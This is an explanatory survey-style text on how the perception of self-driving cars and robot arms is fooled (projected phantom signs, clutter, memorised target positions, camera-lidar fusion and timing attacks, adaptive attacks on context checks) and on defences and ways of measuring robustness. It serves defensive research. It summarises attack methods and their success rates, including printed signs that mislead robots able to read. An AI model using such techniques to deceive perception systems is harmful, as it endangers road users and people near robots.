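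Wang and colleagues trace part of the gap to memory. Once one of these cars has detected a sign, it remembers the sign's type and position until it has driven past. Like any disguise, an attack that hides a sign from such a car has to keep working for as long as the car could detect the sign, whereas a false sign needs to succeed only once. If the car has *n* independent chances to detect a sign and the attack works each time with probability *p*, the overall probabilities are

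hiding: *p*ⁿ; creating: 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If a system remembers anything it detects over 20 independent frames, a hiding attack that works in 90% of single frames succeeds in all 20 only 12% of the time, while a false sign that fools the detector in just 10% of frames succeeds at least once 88% of the time. Consecutive frames resemble one another, so the real difference is smaller, but still large. When Wang and colleagues accounted for memory, some hiding attacks with published success rates of 50% to 90% fell to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker knew the model.

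Memory of this kind protects a car against disguises but makes it more vulnerable to decoys. It may help explain why a Tesla stopped for a stop sign shown for only a fraction of a second, although nobody outside the company knows whether that car's software worked this way.

Wang and colleagues' tests on cars covered only hiding attacks, so their low success rate doesn't apply to projected pedestrians or false signs. The evidence for those comes from demonstrations on a few products, most of them several years old. Tesla's software has changed many times since 2020, and the published experiments don't show how a current car would respond.

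The CHAI experiments did not test any commercial robots. The two models are widely available, but the researchers built or adapted the software around them. A commercial product might combine the same model with a separate distance sensor that stops the vehicle whenever something is in the way. A sign could still cause the model to output a command to move forward, but the sensor would keep the vehicle stopped.

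## How do irrelevant objects distract a robot from its task?

Ordinary objects can distract a robot and make it fail, even without a false sign written for it to read. An arm that reliably puts a ketchup bottle in a bin may pick up the mustard when both are on the table, or knock into a can on the way. If the ketchup has moved, the arm may close its gripper where the bottle used to be. Most of the recent evidence comes from vision-language-action models, which learn by copying people.

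### What a demonstration teaches

Developers usually build such a model in three stages. They start with a vision-language model trained on images and text from the web, so it can already find many named objects in a picture. They then train it on large collections of robot movements. Finally, they fine-tune it on demonstrations of the tasks it will do, in which a person steers the arm by remote control.

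Vo, Hanyu and colleagues (2025), in *Clutter-Robust Vision-Language-Action Models through Object-Centric and Geometry Grounding*, give the usual training objective. Each demonstration yields many samples, and a sample contains the camera images *o*, the state of the robot's joints *q*, the instruction *l* and the short sequence of movements *τ* that the person made next. Training adjusts the model's parameters *θ* to maximise the average of

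log *π*_θ(*τ* | *o*, *q*, *l*),

where *π*_θ is the probability the model gives to the person's movements. Nothing in this formula says which object is the target or which pixels belong to it. The model can therefore learn a shortcut, like a classifier that labels cows partly by the grass under them.

Suppose every demonstration shows one bottle beside a bin, with an instruction that names the bottle. A model could reproduce the movements by grasping the named object or by grasping whatever is on the table. If the bottle always stands in roughly the same place, the model could also move there regardless of what it sees. If the bottle's position varies by one centimetre and the gripper tolerates an error of two centimetres, this never fails in training.

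Training on the demonstrations encourages a model to use the requested object's name only when the name changes the correct movement. If two bottles are on the table and people ask for each equally often, a model that ignores the name can do no better than give each a probability of one half. Its loss is then log 2, or about 0.69, per choice, so training pushes it to use the name.

Vo and colleagues fine-tuned several models on 2,000 demonstrations, each with a single grocery item and a bin. They then put one item on the table and asked for a different one, so the correct response was to leave the item alone. Three related models from the company Physical Intelligence, π0, π0-FAST and π0.5, picked up the wrong item in most pairings, often more than 75% of the time. None of the demonstrations included a request that the robot should refuse.

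### Wrong objects and collisions

Clutter is hard to measure because the number, size, colour and spacing of objects all matter. *Distracted Robot* (Rasouli, Alban and colleagues, 2025) combines them in a single score adapted from research on human vision. The score reflects how much colour, contrast and edge orientation vary across an image at several scales. The researchers calculated it from the robot's own view and from above, because an object hidden from the robot's camera can still obstruct the arm.

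The researchers generated 6,000 simulated scenes for six tasks, such as picking up a Coke can or moving a spoon. Each scene had one to 12 extra household objects, spaced so that the arm could still grasp the target and at least half of the target stayed visible. They tested five models, but two had been trained on data for only some of the tasks. The table shows results for the other three, as percentages of scenes.

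| | SpatialVLA | π0 | CogACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success, original scenes | 58.7 | 71.1 | 74.3 |
| Success, cluttered scenes | 24.0 | 47.0 | 48.0 |
| Success without touching an extra object | 8.4 | 9.3 | 10.2 |
| Contact with an extra object | 68.4 | 84.0 | 87.2 |
| Failure to grasp the target | 44.4 | 28.7 | 39.5 |

Clutter lowered success rates by 24 to 35 percentage points. Collisions are more worrying for home use. CogACT completed the task in 48% of cluttered scenes, but it did so without touching anything else in only 10% of them. Rasouli and colleagues counted any contact as a collision, so many may have been harmless.

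The models failed at different stages. CogACT was better at reaching the right object but often could not grasp it, while π0 was better at grasping but more often failed afterwards. When π0 did not reach the target, its gripper sometimes stayed at least half a metre away, which the researchers interpret as confusion about which object to take. In some scenes a robot took a screwdriver instead of a spoon, or a tin of Spam instead of a can of 7UP. Other failures looked less like confusion, such as when the arm repeatedly grasped and released the correct can without lifting it.

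At least one of the three models succeeded in about 67% of the cluttered scenes. The best single model succeeded in 48%, so the other models succeeded in many of the scenes where it failed.

Success generally fell as the clutter score rose, but the effects of two of the score's components levelled off. Adding objects made little further difference after about five, and most of the drop from hiding part of the target had occurred by the time about 20% of it was covered. Some of the drop in success therefore probably comes from hidden targets and blocked paths, which would hinder even a robot that knew exactly which object was its target.

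The researchers repeated the experiment with π0 on a real arm, in 216 trials with between zero and 16 extra objects. They had fine-tuned it on 42 demonstrations of each skill, all without extra objects. It succeeded in 47% of trials and hit something in 38%. It again succeeded less often as the number of extra objects grew, and even one sometimes made the arm go to the wrong object.

Vo and colleagues saw an even steeper decline. With only the target on the table, the four ordinary models they tested succeeded at least 80% of the time. Success fell below 10% as the researchers added up to seven other items. Picking at random from eight items would succeed 12.5% of the time, so naming the target hardly helped, as one would expect if the models had learned to grasp whatever was there. Even scraps of coloured paper on the table typically lowered success by 10 to 15 percentage points, and π0.5's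 success rate fell to nearly zero.

### Reaching for the target's old place

Many tests of these models use LIBERO, a collection of simulated household tasks. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that LIBERO's test scenes repeat the training scenes with barely visible changes in the objects' positions. A high score therefore can't show whether a model locates the target in the scene or relies on a memorized position.

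*LIBERO-VPro* (2026) describes a test of six models on 40 LIBERO tasks, to which the researchers added different kinds of irrelevant object. Three of the models are *world-action models*, a newer type that also learns to predict how the scene will change. The table shows the percentage of successful trials for five of the models, with the three world-action models last.

| Added object | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 | FastWAM | LingBot-VA | LaWAM |
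|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.0 | 97.2 | 98.8 | 97.0 | 98.5 |
| Same category as the target | 80.0 | 88.3 | 92.3 | 92.3 | 88.8 |
| Same colour | 92.8 | 93.0 | 94.5 | 91.5 | 94.0 |
| Same shape | 88.5 | 91.8 | 92.8 | 92.5 | 90.8 |
| Same use | 93.3 | 94.3 | 94.3 | 86.8 | 94.3 |
| In the arm's usual path | 31.8 | 36.0 | 38.5 | 47.5 | 34.8 |
| At the target's usual place | 4.3 | 22.3 | 4.8 | 8.0 | 14.5 |

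These robots apparently failed mainly because they headed for a memorised position, not because they confused objects that look alike. An object at the target's usual place lowered performance by 75 points or more, while lookalikes lowered it by between 3 and 17 points. The gripper also went to the object at the usual place much more often than to lookalikes.

Putting another object in the target's place also means moving the target, so this result alone can't show which change caused the failures. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested the two changes separately. Adding objects lowered success only slightly for five of the models, including π0, but moving the target lowered it a great deal. When Zhou and colleagues removed the target, the arm still went to the target's usual place and grasped at the air. It made nearly the same movement when the instruction was "xxx".

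Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, moved three objects, left their old places empty, and recorded whether the gripper first closed on the target. π0.5 did so every time when the target had moved less than 20 centimetres, 55% of the time between 20 and 30 centimetres, and 24% of the time beyond that. OpenVLA-OFT never exceeded 5%. The arm therefore goes astray even when the old place is empty. An object standing there hardly distracts the robot, because the robot would have gone there anyway.

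Hiding the target is another way to test for memory. *LIBERO-VPro* masked some or all of the target in the camera images at various stages of the task. The six models still succeeded in 81% to 93% of trials on average, so they could often manage without a clear view of the target as long as it was in its usual place. Success fell much further when the gripper was masked, which suggests that the models rely on vision more to guide the gripper than to find the target.

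The effect also appeared on a real robot arm. π0.5 and LaWAM each performed two tasks, with ten trials per task in each condition. Together, the two models succeeded in 36 of 40 ordinary trials, but in only one of 40 when the researchers moved the target a short distance and put another object in its place.

### Has the model forgotten what the words mean?

Vo and colleagues attribute such failures to training the original vision-language model for action, which gradually weakens its original ability to connect the word "ketchup" to the right bottle. They built a system that makes the connection outside the model, a technique called *object-centric grounding*.

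One network outlines every object in the images from a fixed camera and a camera on the robot's wrist. The software numbers each outline, and an ordinary vision-language model chooses the numbers that match the instruction. The system blanks out everything else before the images reach the robot's model. It also replaces colour with estimated depth, which Vo and colleagues call *geometric grounding*, so the images show the shapes of the target and the bin but not their surface appearance.

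The table shows how much each step helped π0 among other objects. The figures are percentages of successful trials.

| Version of the system | Items from the demonstrations | New items |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary π0 | 5 | 11 |
| Irrelevant regions blanked out, each camera handled separately | 71 | 57 |
| Target also matched between the two cameras | 83 | 70 |
| Colour also replaced with depth | 85 | 78 |

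Most of the gain came from blanking out the other objects. Depth helped mainly with new items, where a model that had learned particular colours and labels would be at a disadvantage. With some shortcuts in the processing, an average trial took 29.8 seconds, compared with 26.5 for ordinary π0. The system can still fail in dense clutter, for example when the first network outlines two touching objects as one.

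These gains show that π0 could make the necessary movements and that its main problem was choosing the object. They don't show that it had lost the meanings of the words. With the other objects removed from the image, π0 can succeed by grasping whatever is on the table, as it did in training. The system would therefore help just as much if π0 had retained the meanings but had never needed to use them.

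Zhang and colleagues tested the explanation more directly by examining *attention*, the weights a network uses to combine information from different parts of its input. In PaliGemma, the vision-language model underlying both π0 and π0.5, attention from an object's name shifts to the object's new position when it moves. π0 had already lost this link by the end of its general robot training, before it was fine-tuned on LIBERO. π0.5 still had it after fine-tuning, when its attention to the moved object was 6.4 times the average for the image. Erosion is therefore a good explanation for π0, but it doesn't explain why π0.5 also kept returning to the object's old position.

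In π0.5, an instruction can influence the movement directly or through the regions of the image that match its words. Zhang and colleagues blocked each route in turn, using 200 simulated trials in which the target had moved. The unmodified model reached the target in 29 trials, compared with none when the image route was blocked and 64 when the direct route was blocked. The model was evidently using the image, but the direct route was pulling the arm towards the remembered place.

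When the target was in its usual place, π0.5 reached it in 199 of 200 trials with the direct route blocked. Ordinary demonstrations can't reveal the conflict between the two routes, because in them both lead to the same spot.

The researchers then strengthened the route through the image and suppressed the direct one, without new training. In one set of tasks with moved targets, success rose from 16.6% to 40.8%, so the arm could reach and grasp the target in at least some of the tasks it had failed before. The method did not help with a bottle of barbecue sauce, whose name π0.5 barely linked to the right object, so the strength of this link can vary between objects within one model.

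Models also differ in what triggers the memory. When the researchers left a scene unchanged but asked for a different object, OpenVLA-OFT and two other models went to the location from the scene's original task. π0 and π0-FAST went to where the newly named object had been in training, and π0.5 usually did too.

### Training on edited scenes

If a model doesn't learn from its demonstrations which objects to ignore, the obvious remedy is to add irrelevant objects to them. Rasouli and colleagues did this with π0, and its success rate on a real robot arm rose from 47% to 65%. Collecting such demonstrations takes time because someone has to arrange every scene and steer the arm.

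Pakdamansavoji, Pourkeshavarz and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Robotic Manipulation Robustness via NICE Scene Surgery*, edited images from existing demonstrations. Their method, NICE, finds the objects in an image and uses the instruction to identify the target. It then edits other objects by removing them and filling in the background, giving them a new colour or texture, or replacing them with objects from an image generator. The target and the free path to it stay the same, so the recorded movements are still correct.

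Researchers started with nine demonstrations of each skill, all with eight extra objects on the table, and made 54 edited versions. They fine-tuned π0 on four sets of data and tested each of the four resulting models in the same 216 real-world trials, for a total of 864. *Target confusion* means that the arm reached for the wrong object.

| Training data | Success, % | Collisions, % | Target confusion, % |
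|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes with only the target objects | 47 | 38 | 34 |
| The same, plus the nine demonstrations | 53 | 22 | 16 |
| The same, plus real scenes with various amounts of clutter | 65 | 27 | 14 |
| The same, plus the edited scenes | 64 | 15 | 10 |

The paper's headline gain of 11 percentage points is relative to training on the nine unedited demonstrations, and the gain over training on uncluttered scenes is 17 points. If the trials are independent, the 95% interval for the 11-point gain is about 2 to 20 points. The drops in collisions from 22% to 15% and in confusion from 16% to 10% are small enough to be due to chance. The figures in the first and third rows match those of Rasouli and colleagues, and the two teams share members, so they probably come from the same trials, not a replication.

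Training on edited scenes worked almost as well overall as training on real ones, but for simply picking up an object, real scenes gave 80% success and edited ones 67%. Pakdamansavoji and colleagues attribute this gap to the fact that NICE never moves the target, so the model doesn't practise grasping it in new positions. For the same reason, this kind of editing should do little to stop a model relying on memorised positions. Moving the target in the image would make the robot's recorded movement wrong, so the software would have to compute a new one.

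### Why the studies disagree about lookalikes

In *LIBERO-VPro*, objects that resembled the target had little effect on performance, but in the trials by Pakdamansavoji and colleagues, the model trained without clutter reached for a wrong object 34% of the time. The difference is probably due to whether the robot could rely on the target's position. In the LIBERO tests, the target stayed where it had been in training, so a model that had memorised the position would ignore a lookalike without having to tell the two apart. In the real trials, the target appeared in nine positions, so memorising them was less useful.

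Lee, Mo and Han (2026), in *Bring My Cup! Personalizing Vision-Language-Action Models with Visual Attentive Prompting*, made the choice harder still by putting three objects of the same kind in front of a real arm and asking for one of them as "my cup" or "my slipper". π0.5 chose correctly 30% of the time, about as often as random choice would, because it had never seen the owner's item and the instruction didn't describe it. Adding a written description raised success to between 40% and 45%. Success reached 80% when separate software used photographs of the right item to find it in the scene and highlight it in the image.

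The models' training may matter as much as the tasks. Extra objects barely affected π0 in tests by Fei and colleagues, but lowered its success rate by 24 points in tests by Rasouli and colleagues. Fei and colleagues used a version trained on LIBERO's fixed layouts, while Rasouli and colleagues used one trained on large collections of real robot recordings and also included partly hidden targets. The effect of training remains an inference, because none of these studies trained one model on both fixed and varied positions and then tested it with the same lookalikes.

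The studies agree more about objects that get in the way. An object in the arm's usual path cut success rates to between 32% and 48% for the five models in the *LIBERO-VPro* table, and Rasouli and colleagues recorded collisions in most of their cluttered simulations. But their study, like that of Pakdamansavoji and colleagues, still counted a trial as a success if the arm hit something and then finished the task.

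## What makes robot perception harder to fool, and at what cost?

Training on edited scenes made a robot arm less distractible, and energy scores can flag some objects unlike those in a model's training data. Neither would have helped the Tesla that braked for a projected pedestrian much, because the projection looked like a pedestrian. Other remedies check a detection against something other than the object's appearance, such as its surroundings, data from a second sensor or images from a moment earlier.

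### Four checks on a road sign

Nassi and colleagues, who projected that pedestrian, also built GhostBusters, a countermeasure against false road signs. When a detector finds a sign, four small neural networks each examine one aspect of it.

- The context network receives the picture around the sign, with the sign itself masked out, and estimates whether a sign belongs there.
- The surface network receives the sign in full colour and looks for bricks or leaves showing through.
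- The light network receives only the brightness of each pixel, because a projected sign usually gives off more light than a real one.
- The depth network receives the shift of each pixel between frames. As the car moves, a real sign shifts against its background, while a projected one moves together with the wall behind it.

A fifth network combines the results of the other four. Keeping those four separate makes it harder for the system to rely only on one obvious clue, such as brightness.

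In tests, GhostBusters caught 99.4% of the projected signs at a threshold that rejected no real ones. A single network trained for the same task caught 97.6%. Adding GhostBusters to the seven sign detectors cut the share of projected signs they accepted from between 81% and nearly 100% to less than 1% on average. Each check took 1.2 milliseconds on a desktop graphics card, so GhostBusters adds little computing time.

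The test pictures were probably easier than real traffic. The researchers filmed real signs on city streets at night and false ones projected onto nine surfaces, then set aside a fifth of the pictures for testing, so many test pictures probably show the same walls and streets as the training pictures. A human driver would probably obey a stop sign that someone printed and nailed to a post, and the method also has little basis for rejecting one, because its light, surface, depth and position are all normal.

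Wrongly rejecting real signs is the more serious drawback. If about half of the 5,108 test pictures showed real signs, finding no errors doesn't rule out an error rate as high as about 1 in 850. Real signs also vastly outnumber false ones. If a car meets one projected sign for every million real signs, and the check wrongly rejects one real sign in 10,000, the check discards 100 real signs for every false one it catches. Some of those real signs will be stop signs.

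### Do the objects belong together?

GhostBusters checks whether a sign is in a plausible place. *Connecting the Dots* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) instead checks whether the objects in a scene fit together. For example, stickers on a stop sign can make a detector misclassify it as a speed-limit sign. Speed-limit signs rarely stand beside pedestrian crossings, so a crossing next to the sign is evidence that the detector is wrong.

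Their system links every region that might contain an object to all the other regions and to the scene as a whole. It uses these links to compute a list of numbers for each region, called its *context profile*. For each kind of object, the researchers trained an *auto-encoder*, a network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. An auto-encoder trained on the profiles of speed-limit signs reconstructs those profiles well and others badly. A large reconstruction error therefore suggests that the region's label is wrong.

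They tested the system on 1,000 altered stop signs that the detector had misread. The table shows how many the system caught as they allowed more false alarms.

| Unaltered regions wrongly flagged | 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered signs caught, full system | 54% | 74% | 89% | 93% |
| Altered signs caught, without the links between regions | 33% | 64% | 83% | 91% |
| Altered signs caught by an older method that ignores context | 0% | 0% | 3% | 8% |

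Context helps most when false alarms have to be rare. But even a 0.1% false alarm rate is high for a robot, since a detector that proposes 50 regions per frame at 30 frames a second would raise 1.5 false alarms every second.

A strange profile also doesn't show that anyone has tampered with the scene, because it can come from unfamiliar data as well as from an attack, as Yin, Li and colleagues (2021) point out in *ADC*. For example, such a system would flag a sofa left on the pavement on moving day.

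Context can improve detection when nobody is attacking. For *Deep neural networks can be improved using human-derived contextual expectations* (2016), Katti, Peelen and Arun showed people scenes without cars or pedestrians and asked how likely a car or pedestrian was to appear in each scene, where it would be, and how large. They trained a model to predict these expectations from heavily blurred scenes and combined its predictions with the scores of two standard networks. Accuracy rose by 0.3 to 1.9 percentage points across all scenes, and by up to 3.8 points on scenes similar to the ones people had rated.

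The combined system accepted weaker evidence for a car on a motorway and required stronger evidence for one at a bar counter. The stricter requirement removes false alarms in unlikely places, but it must also make the system more likely to miss a real person somewhere unexpected. CRTNet, built by Bomatter and colleagues, guards against that error by giving an object's appearance more weight than its surroundings when the model can identify the object confidently. This also helps a good decoy, because it looks convincing enough for the model to identify it confidently as the real thing.

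### Attacks that change several objects

*Connecting the Dots* assumed that an attacker would alter only one object. A year later, Yin and colleagues, including some of the same researchers, dropped that assumption. Their attack first changes the image until the detector gives the wrong label. It then calculates which context profiles the auto-encoders would accept and changes the image further to produce them, while keeping the wrong label. In one example, the attack made the detector label a car as a television and part of the car park as a table, which made the television more plausible.

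The table gives their results on PASCAL VOC, a collection of everyday photographs. The last column, calculated from the other two, is the share of all attempts that succeeded completely.

| Type of attack | Fooled the detector | Of those, passed the check | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the check | 97.0% | 19.9% | 19% |
| Uses full knowledge of the check | 88.6% | 90.5% | 80% |
| Uses a home-made copy of the system | 88.1% | 92.3% | 81% |
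| Uses full knowledge, but changes only the target object | 66.7% | 88.7% | 59% |

The check cuts the attack's success rate from 97% to 19% when the attacker doesn't know about it, but an informed attacker still succeeds 80% of the time. The check also raises many false alarms, because its threshold was set to flag 10% of unaltered pictures. More crowded scenes are harder to attack. In another collection, which averaged 7.7 objects per picture instead of 2.3, the informed attack succeeded completely about 73% of the time.

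In *Zero-Query Transfer Attacks on Context-Aware Object Detectors*, Cai, Rane and colleagues (2022) gave the attacker only one attempt and no feedback from the target system. They attacked a simpler check, which flags a picture if any two of its labels never appeared together in training. It would flag a boat beside a stop sign but not a boat on water. Their attack chooses a set of false labels that pass this check and are easy to produce.

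With the largest changes to the image, the attack that used context succeeded 51% to 62% of the time against three detectors that the researchers had not used to design it, compared with 25% to 30% for an attack that ignored context. With the smallest changes, the success rates fell to 23% to 28% with context and 14% to 18% without it. Cai and colleagues also assumed that the attacker knew which objects went together in the target's training data, which they say is rarely the case in practice.

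Both teams changed pixels across digital images. UC Riverside, where most of these researchers worked, describes an attacker who does this with malware in a vehicle's software. Such an attacker can change a second object with almost no extra effort. Someone working in the street would have to turn the stop sign into a speed-limit sign and also remove the crossing, which takes time and attracts attention. Context checks should therefore help more against physical attacks than these results suggest. But a determined deceiver will fake the surroundings too, as the crews who tended Ukraine's wooden missile launchers did.

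### What a second sensor adds

Suppose a robot has two sensors, each of which detects 95% of real objects and is fooled by harmless objects 5% of the time. If their errors are independent, requiring both to agree cuts false positives to 0.25% (0.05 × 0.05) but lowers detection to about 90% (0.95 × 0.95). If the robot instead reacts when either sensor detects something, it detects 99.75% of real objects but has false positives 9.75% of the time.

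Errors often have a shared cause, though. Fog can degrade both a camera and a lidar, for instance. If *p* is the chance that one sensor errs and *ρ* is the correlation between the two sensors' errors, the chance that both err together is

*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*).

The table applies the same correlation to false alarms and misses.

| | Independent errors (*ρ* = 0) | Partly shared (*ρ* = 0.2) | Always shared (*ρ* = 1) |
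|---|---|---|---|
| False positives, both sensors must agree | 0.25% | 1.2% | 5% |
| Real objects detected, both must agree | 90.25% | 91.2% | 95% |
| False positives, either sensor is enough | 9.75% | 8.8% | 5% |
| Real objects detected, either is enough | 99.75% | 98.8% | 95% |

Even a correlation of 0.2 between the sensors' errors makes false positives almost five times as common under the agreement rule. If the sensors always err together, the second one adds nothing. Attackers look for causes of error that the sensors share, so an error rate measured in ordinary driving doesn't apply to attacks.

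In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (2021), Cao, Wang and colleagues designed 3D-printable objects shaped so that camera and lidar perception would both fail to detect them. Attacks can also exploit how software matches data from the two sensors. A camera gives an object's direction but not its distance, so a false cluster of lidar points in the same direction as a real car can seem to match the car's image. *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) introduced this *frustum attack*, named after the wedge of space behind a rectangle in an image. According to *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, the attack worked against all eight perception systems tested, including some that combined camera and lidar.

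The same survey describes a timing attack in which delaying the lidar data by a single frame reduced a system's 3D detection accuracy by 88.5%. If the lidar scans ten times a second, that delay puts its data a tenth of a second behind the camera's. In that time, an oncoming car with a closing speed of 40 metres a second gets 4 metres closer, so the two sensors could give different positions for the car even when both are working perfectly.

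In *Cross-Modal Phantom*, Khan and Hasan (2026) simulated an attack that puts the same false object in both camera and lidar data. They inserted matching image patches and lidar points into 400 recorded street scenes, and the software detected the false object in 342 of them (85.5%). The false objects came from real cars and pedestrians in other scenes, so the test mainly shows that the software detects good copies of real objects. Khan and Hasan published no success rate for false data in only one sensor, so their results don't show how much the match between sensors mattered.

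A real attack of this kind would be much harder, because the attacker would have to project an infrared pattern and inject lidar signals so that both arrived at the right place within about a tenth of a second, while the car was moving. Half of the false pedestrians detected also had a confidence of 0.56 or less, just above the threshold of 0.5. Raising the threshold would remove many of them, but it would also cause the system to miss some real pedestrians.

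Modern fusion software often uses a neural network that learns how much weight to give each sensor, instead of following either rule in the table. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, tested five networks that combine camera and radar, two for detecting objects and three for estimating distance. They disturbed one sensor at a time. For the camera, they simulated eight problems, including a dirty lens, sound waves that shake the image stabiliser and an extra lens held in front. Moderately disturbing the camera caused severe errors, even though the radar data were untouched. Disturbing the radar did much less harm.

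Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the networks' dependence on the camera, which supplies far more data than the radar. In some respects, the car therefore has only one source of evidence. They recommend estimating each sensor's current reliability and giving more weight to the other when one degrades. With this approach, however, an attacker who can make the camera seem unreliable may get the car to trust a radar reading that they have also falsified.

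### Checks over time

A second look from the same sensor can also help if enough has changed since the first. *AD²* (2026) proposes a network that flags inconsistencies between successive images and between images from cameras with overlapping views. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) instead compares the rectangles drawn around objects in a single image with the outlines of those objects, since an attack designed for one may leave the other intact.

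A simpler defence is to require a detection to last. In tests by Nassi and colleagues, a Tesla recognised every projected stop sign shown for longer than 416 milliseconds, and the sign in the hamburger advertisement lasted 500 milliseconds. A common rule that requires three detections at 30 frames a second would have accepted that sign after a tenth of a second, while a rule that requires a full second would have rejected it. But a car at 45 mph travels 20 metres in that second, which is a long way to go before responding to a real sign or pedestrian.

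The attacker can also leave the sign up longer, though people are then more likely to notice it. A stable illusion may easily pass a persistence test. Shuvo and Hossain suggest that their painted cars work at low speeds partly because the camera captures enough frames for the illusion to build up in the detector's memory.

Checking how an object's image changes as the car moves is a stricter test than checking that the object is still there. When a car halves its distance to a real pedestrian, the pedestrian should double in height in the image, and their feet should stay on the same patch of road. A picture of a person projected onto a distant wall can look like someone standing nearby, but it grows too slowly as the car approaches. The test requires a good estimate of the car's own movement, and a moving projector could still imitate the expected changes.

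### Slow down, look again or ask

A robot can slow down and take a second look at an object before deciding whether to ignore it or stop for it. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a box in its path hides a child. The penalty is 10 for stopping for an empty box, 1,000 for hitting a child, and 1 for slowing down to take a second look. After the second look, the robot makes the right choice 90% of the time. These numbers are invented, and to keep the arithmetic simple, the penalty for hitting a child is set far too low.

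| Action | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Drive on | 0.05 × 1,000 = 50 |
| Stop | 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 |
| Slow down, look again, then choose | 1 + 0.05 × 0.1 × 1,000 + 0.95 × 0.1 × 10 = 6.95 |

With a more realistic penalty for hitting a child, say 10,000, the last option would carry a penalty of 51.95 and stopping would be best. The second look is worthwhile only if it is reliable enough for what is at stake. It also helps much less if the same thing misleads the robot again. Looking from a different viewpoint makes this less likely, for example when a picture is painted to look solid from only one spot. A robot arm can move its camera half a metre to check, but a car on a motorway usually can't.

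Slowing down also makes later mistakes less harmful. A car braking at 7 metres per second squared needs about 29 metres to stop from 45 mph, but about 7 metres from half that speed. However, slowing down causes delay and increases the risk of being hit from behind.

Asking a person takes longer still. The reviewers in Baltimore County needed up to two minutes to cancel the alert about the crisp packet, and a car at 45 mph covers 2.4 kilometres in that time, so it would have to slow down or stop before asking. Cars may also have to wait for someone to be free. If 3,000 cars each ask for one minute of help every hour, they keep 50 people busy all the time. If a power cut turns off a city's traffic lights, many of the cars may ask at once, and most will have to wait.

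Designers often make robots stop as a fallback when they are unsure what to do. This suits a delivery robot in an empty yard, but a stationary car is dangerous on a motorway or a railway crossing, and a drone can hover only until its battery runs low. A robot that always stops when in doubt is also easy to immobilise. The activists who put cones on robotaxis only needed the cars to stay where they were, whatever the software took the cones to be. Thieves could use the same weakness to hold a delivery robot in place while they empty it.

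The checks described above can make this worse. A context check flags scenes that don't make sense. If the robot stops at each flag, someone who wants to stop it but can't get a false object past the check can arrange a strange scene instead. A better fallback moves the robot out of danger first, for example by pulling a car over, and tells an operator what triggered the flag. It might also limit how often a fleet's robots can stop at one location before a person investigates.

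### Can a vision-language model supply the missing context?

Large vision-language models are the only remedy in this section that can readily take into account what people are trying to do. If an operator told one that a removal firm was coming at four, it might treat a sofa on the pavement as normal. It might also recognise a rolling roadblock, for which ordinary driving software would need a special rule.

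Such a model is useful on a robot only if it answers correctly and soon enough. If it takes two seconds, a car at 45 mph travels 40 metres before the answer arrives, which is farther than its stopping distance. At 11 mph, the car travels about 10 metres in that time and can stop in less than 2 metres. A sensible design therefore leaves emergency braking to faster software and uses the larger model once the robot has slowed down, or for decisions that can wait, such as whether to overtake a parked lorry.

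Accuracy matters most if the model can cancel a warning. Suppose one in 20 of a robot's stops is for a real hazard, and a model that reviews the stops is right 90% of the time. In 1,000 stops, it correctly cancels 855 false alarms and wrongly cancels 5 real warnings. Those 5 errors may be acceptable for a slow warehouse robot, but not for a car. There is some reason for caution, because GPT-5 often missed unexpected objects in the ORIC test, and a model reviewing stops would have to interpret such objects.

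*Toward Inherently Robust VLMs Against Visual Perception Attacks* (2025) reports that vision-language models, without special training, resisted attacks on driving perception much better than conventional networks when the attacks were new to both. This evidence is useful if attackers keep targeting conventional networks, but they have already started to design attacks for vision-language models, as in *Transferable Spatial Temporal Coherence Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Vision Language Models* (2026). Zhou and colleagues discuss using large models to monitor fused sensors, but say that the models' calibration, delay and robustness still have to be established.

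### Does more context make a robot safer?

More context usually helps a robot's perception in ordinary conditions, and it also stops many simple attacks. But each new source of context gives attackers something else to falsify. The printed signs used by Burbano and colleagues, for example, worked only because the robot could read.

A new source of information helps a robot more when it is hard to fake. Repainting a crossing takes longer than printing a sign, and feeding matching false signals to two sensors takes equipment and skill, but adding a false calendar entry for a school play may take only a stolen password. Sources also help more when they fail for different reasons. A map, a camera and a message from a road crew are normally three separate pieces of evidence, but the map and the message are not independent if the message was used to update the map.

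False context causes delays if it can only make a robot more cautious, but it can cause a collision if it can cancel a warning. Designers can treat these two uses differently. For example, a delivery robot could stop for any handwritten sign but require its operator's confirmation before following a sign to go ahead. The robot would then be hard to lure into danger, but anyone could stop it by writing a sign.

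## How can anyone tell whether a robot's perception is robust enough?

GhostBusters, the countermeasure against projected road signs, caught 99.4% of them in its test. An engineer thinking of installing it would also want to know how it performs in fog, on other streets, and against an attacker who has bought a copy to practise on. "Robust" has several meanings, and a single score can't cover them all.

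### Average cases, hard cases and chosen cases

*Average accuracy* is the share of test cases that a system gets right, so kinds of cases that appear more often in the test count for more. *Natural robustness* means that accuracy stays acceptable in every condition the robot can be expected to meet, including rare ones. *Adversarial robustness* means that accuracy stays acceptable even when someone searches for inputs that make the system fail. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) makes the same distinction between natural and adversarial robustness, and links natural robustness to distribution shift.

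Let ℓ(*x*) be 1 if the system makes an error on input *x* and 0 if it doesn't. Then

average error = E[ℓ(*x*)],

worst-condition error = max over conditions *c* of E[ℓ(*x*) | *c*],

error under attack = max of ℓ(*x*) over every *x* the attacker can produce,

where E stands for the average. Suppose a delivery robot misreads 0.1% of scenes in clear weather and 20% in fog, and it is foggy 1% of the time. Its average error is 0.3% and its worst-condition error is 20%. If an attacker can produce even one scene that fools the robot, its error under attack is 100%. Halving the error in clear weather would improve the average to 0.25% and change nothing else.

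Real systems show similar gaps. π0.5 nearly always succeeded in ordinary *LIBERO-VPro* trials but usually failed when another object stood in the target's usual place. The context check attacked by Yin and colleagues stopped most attacks designed without knowledge of it, but few designed to get past it.

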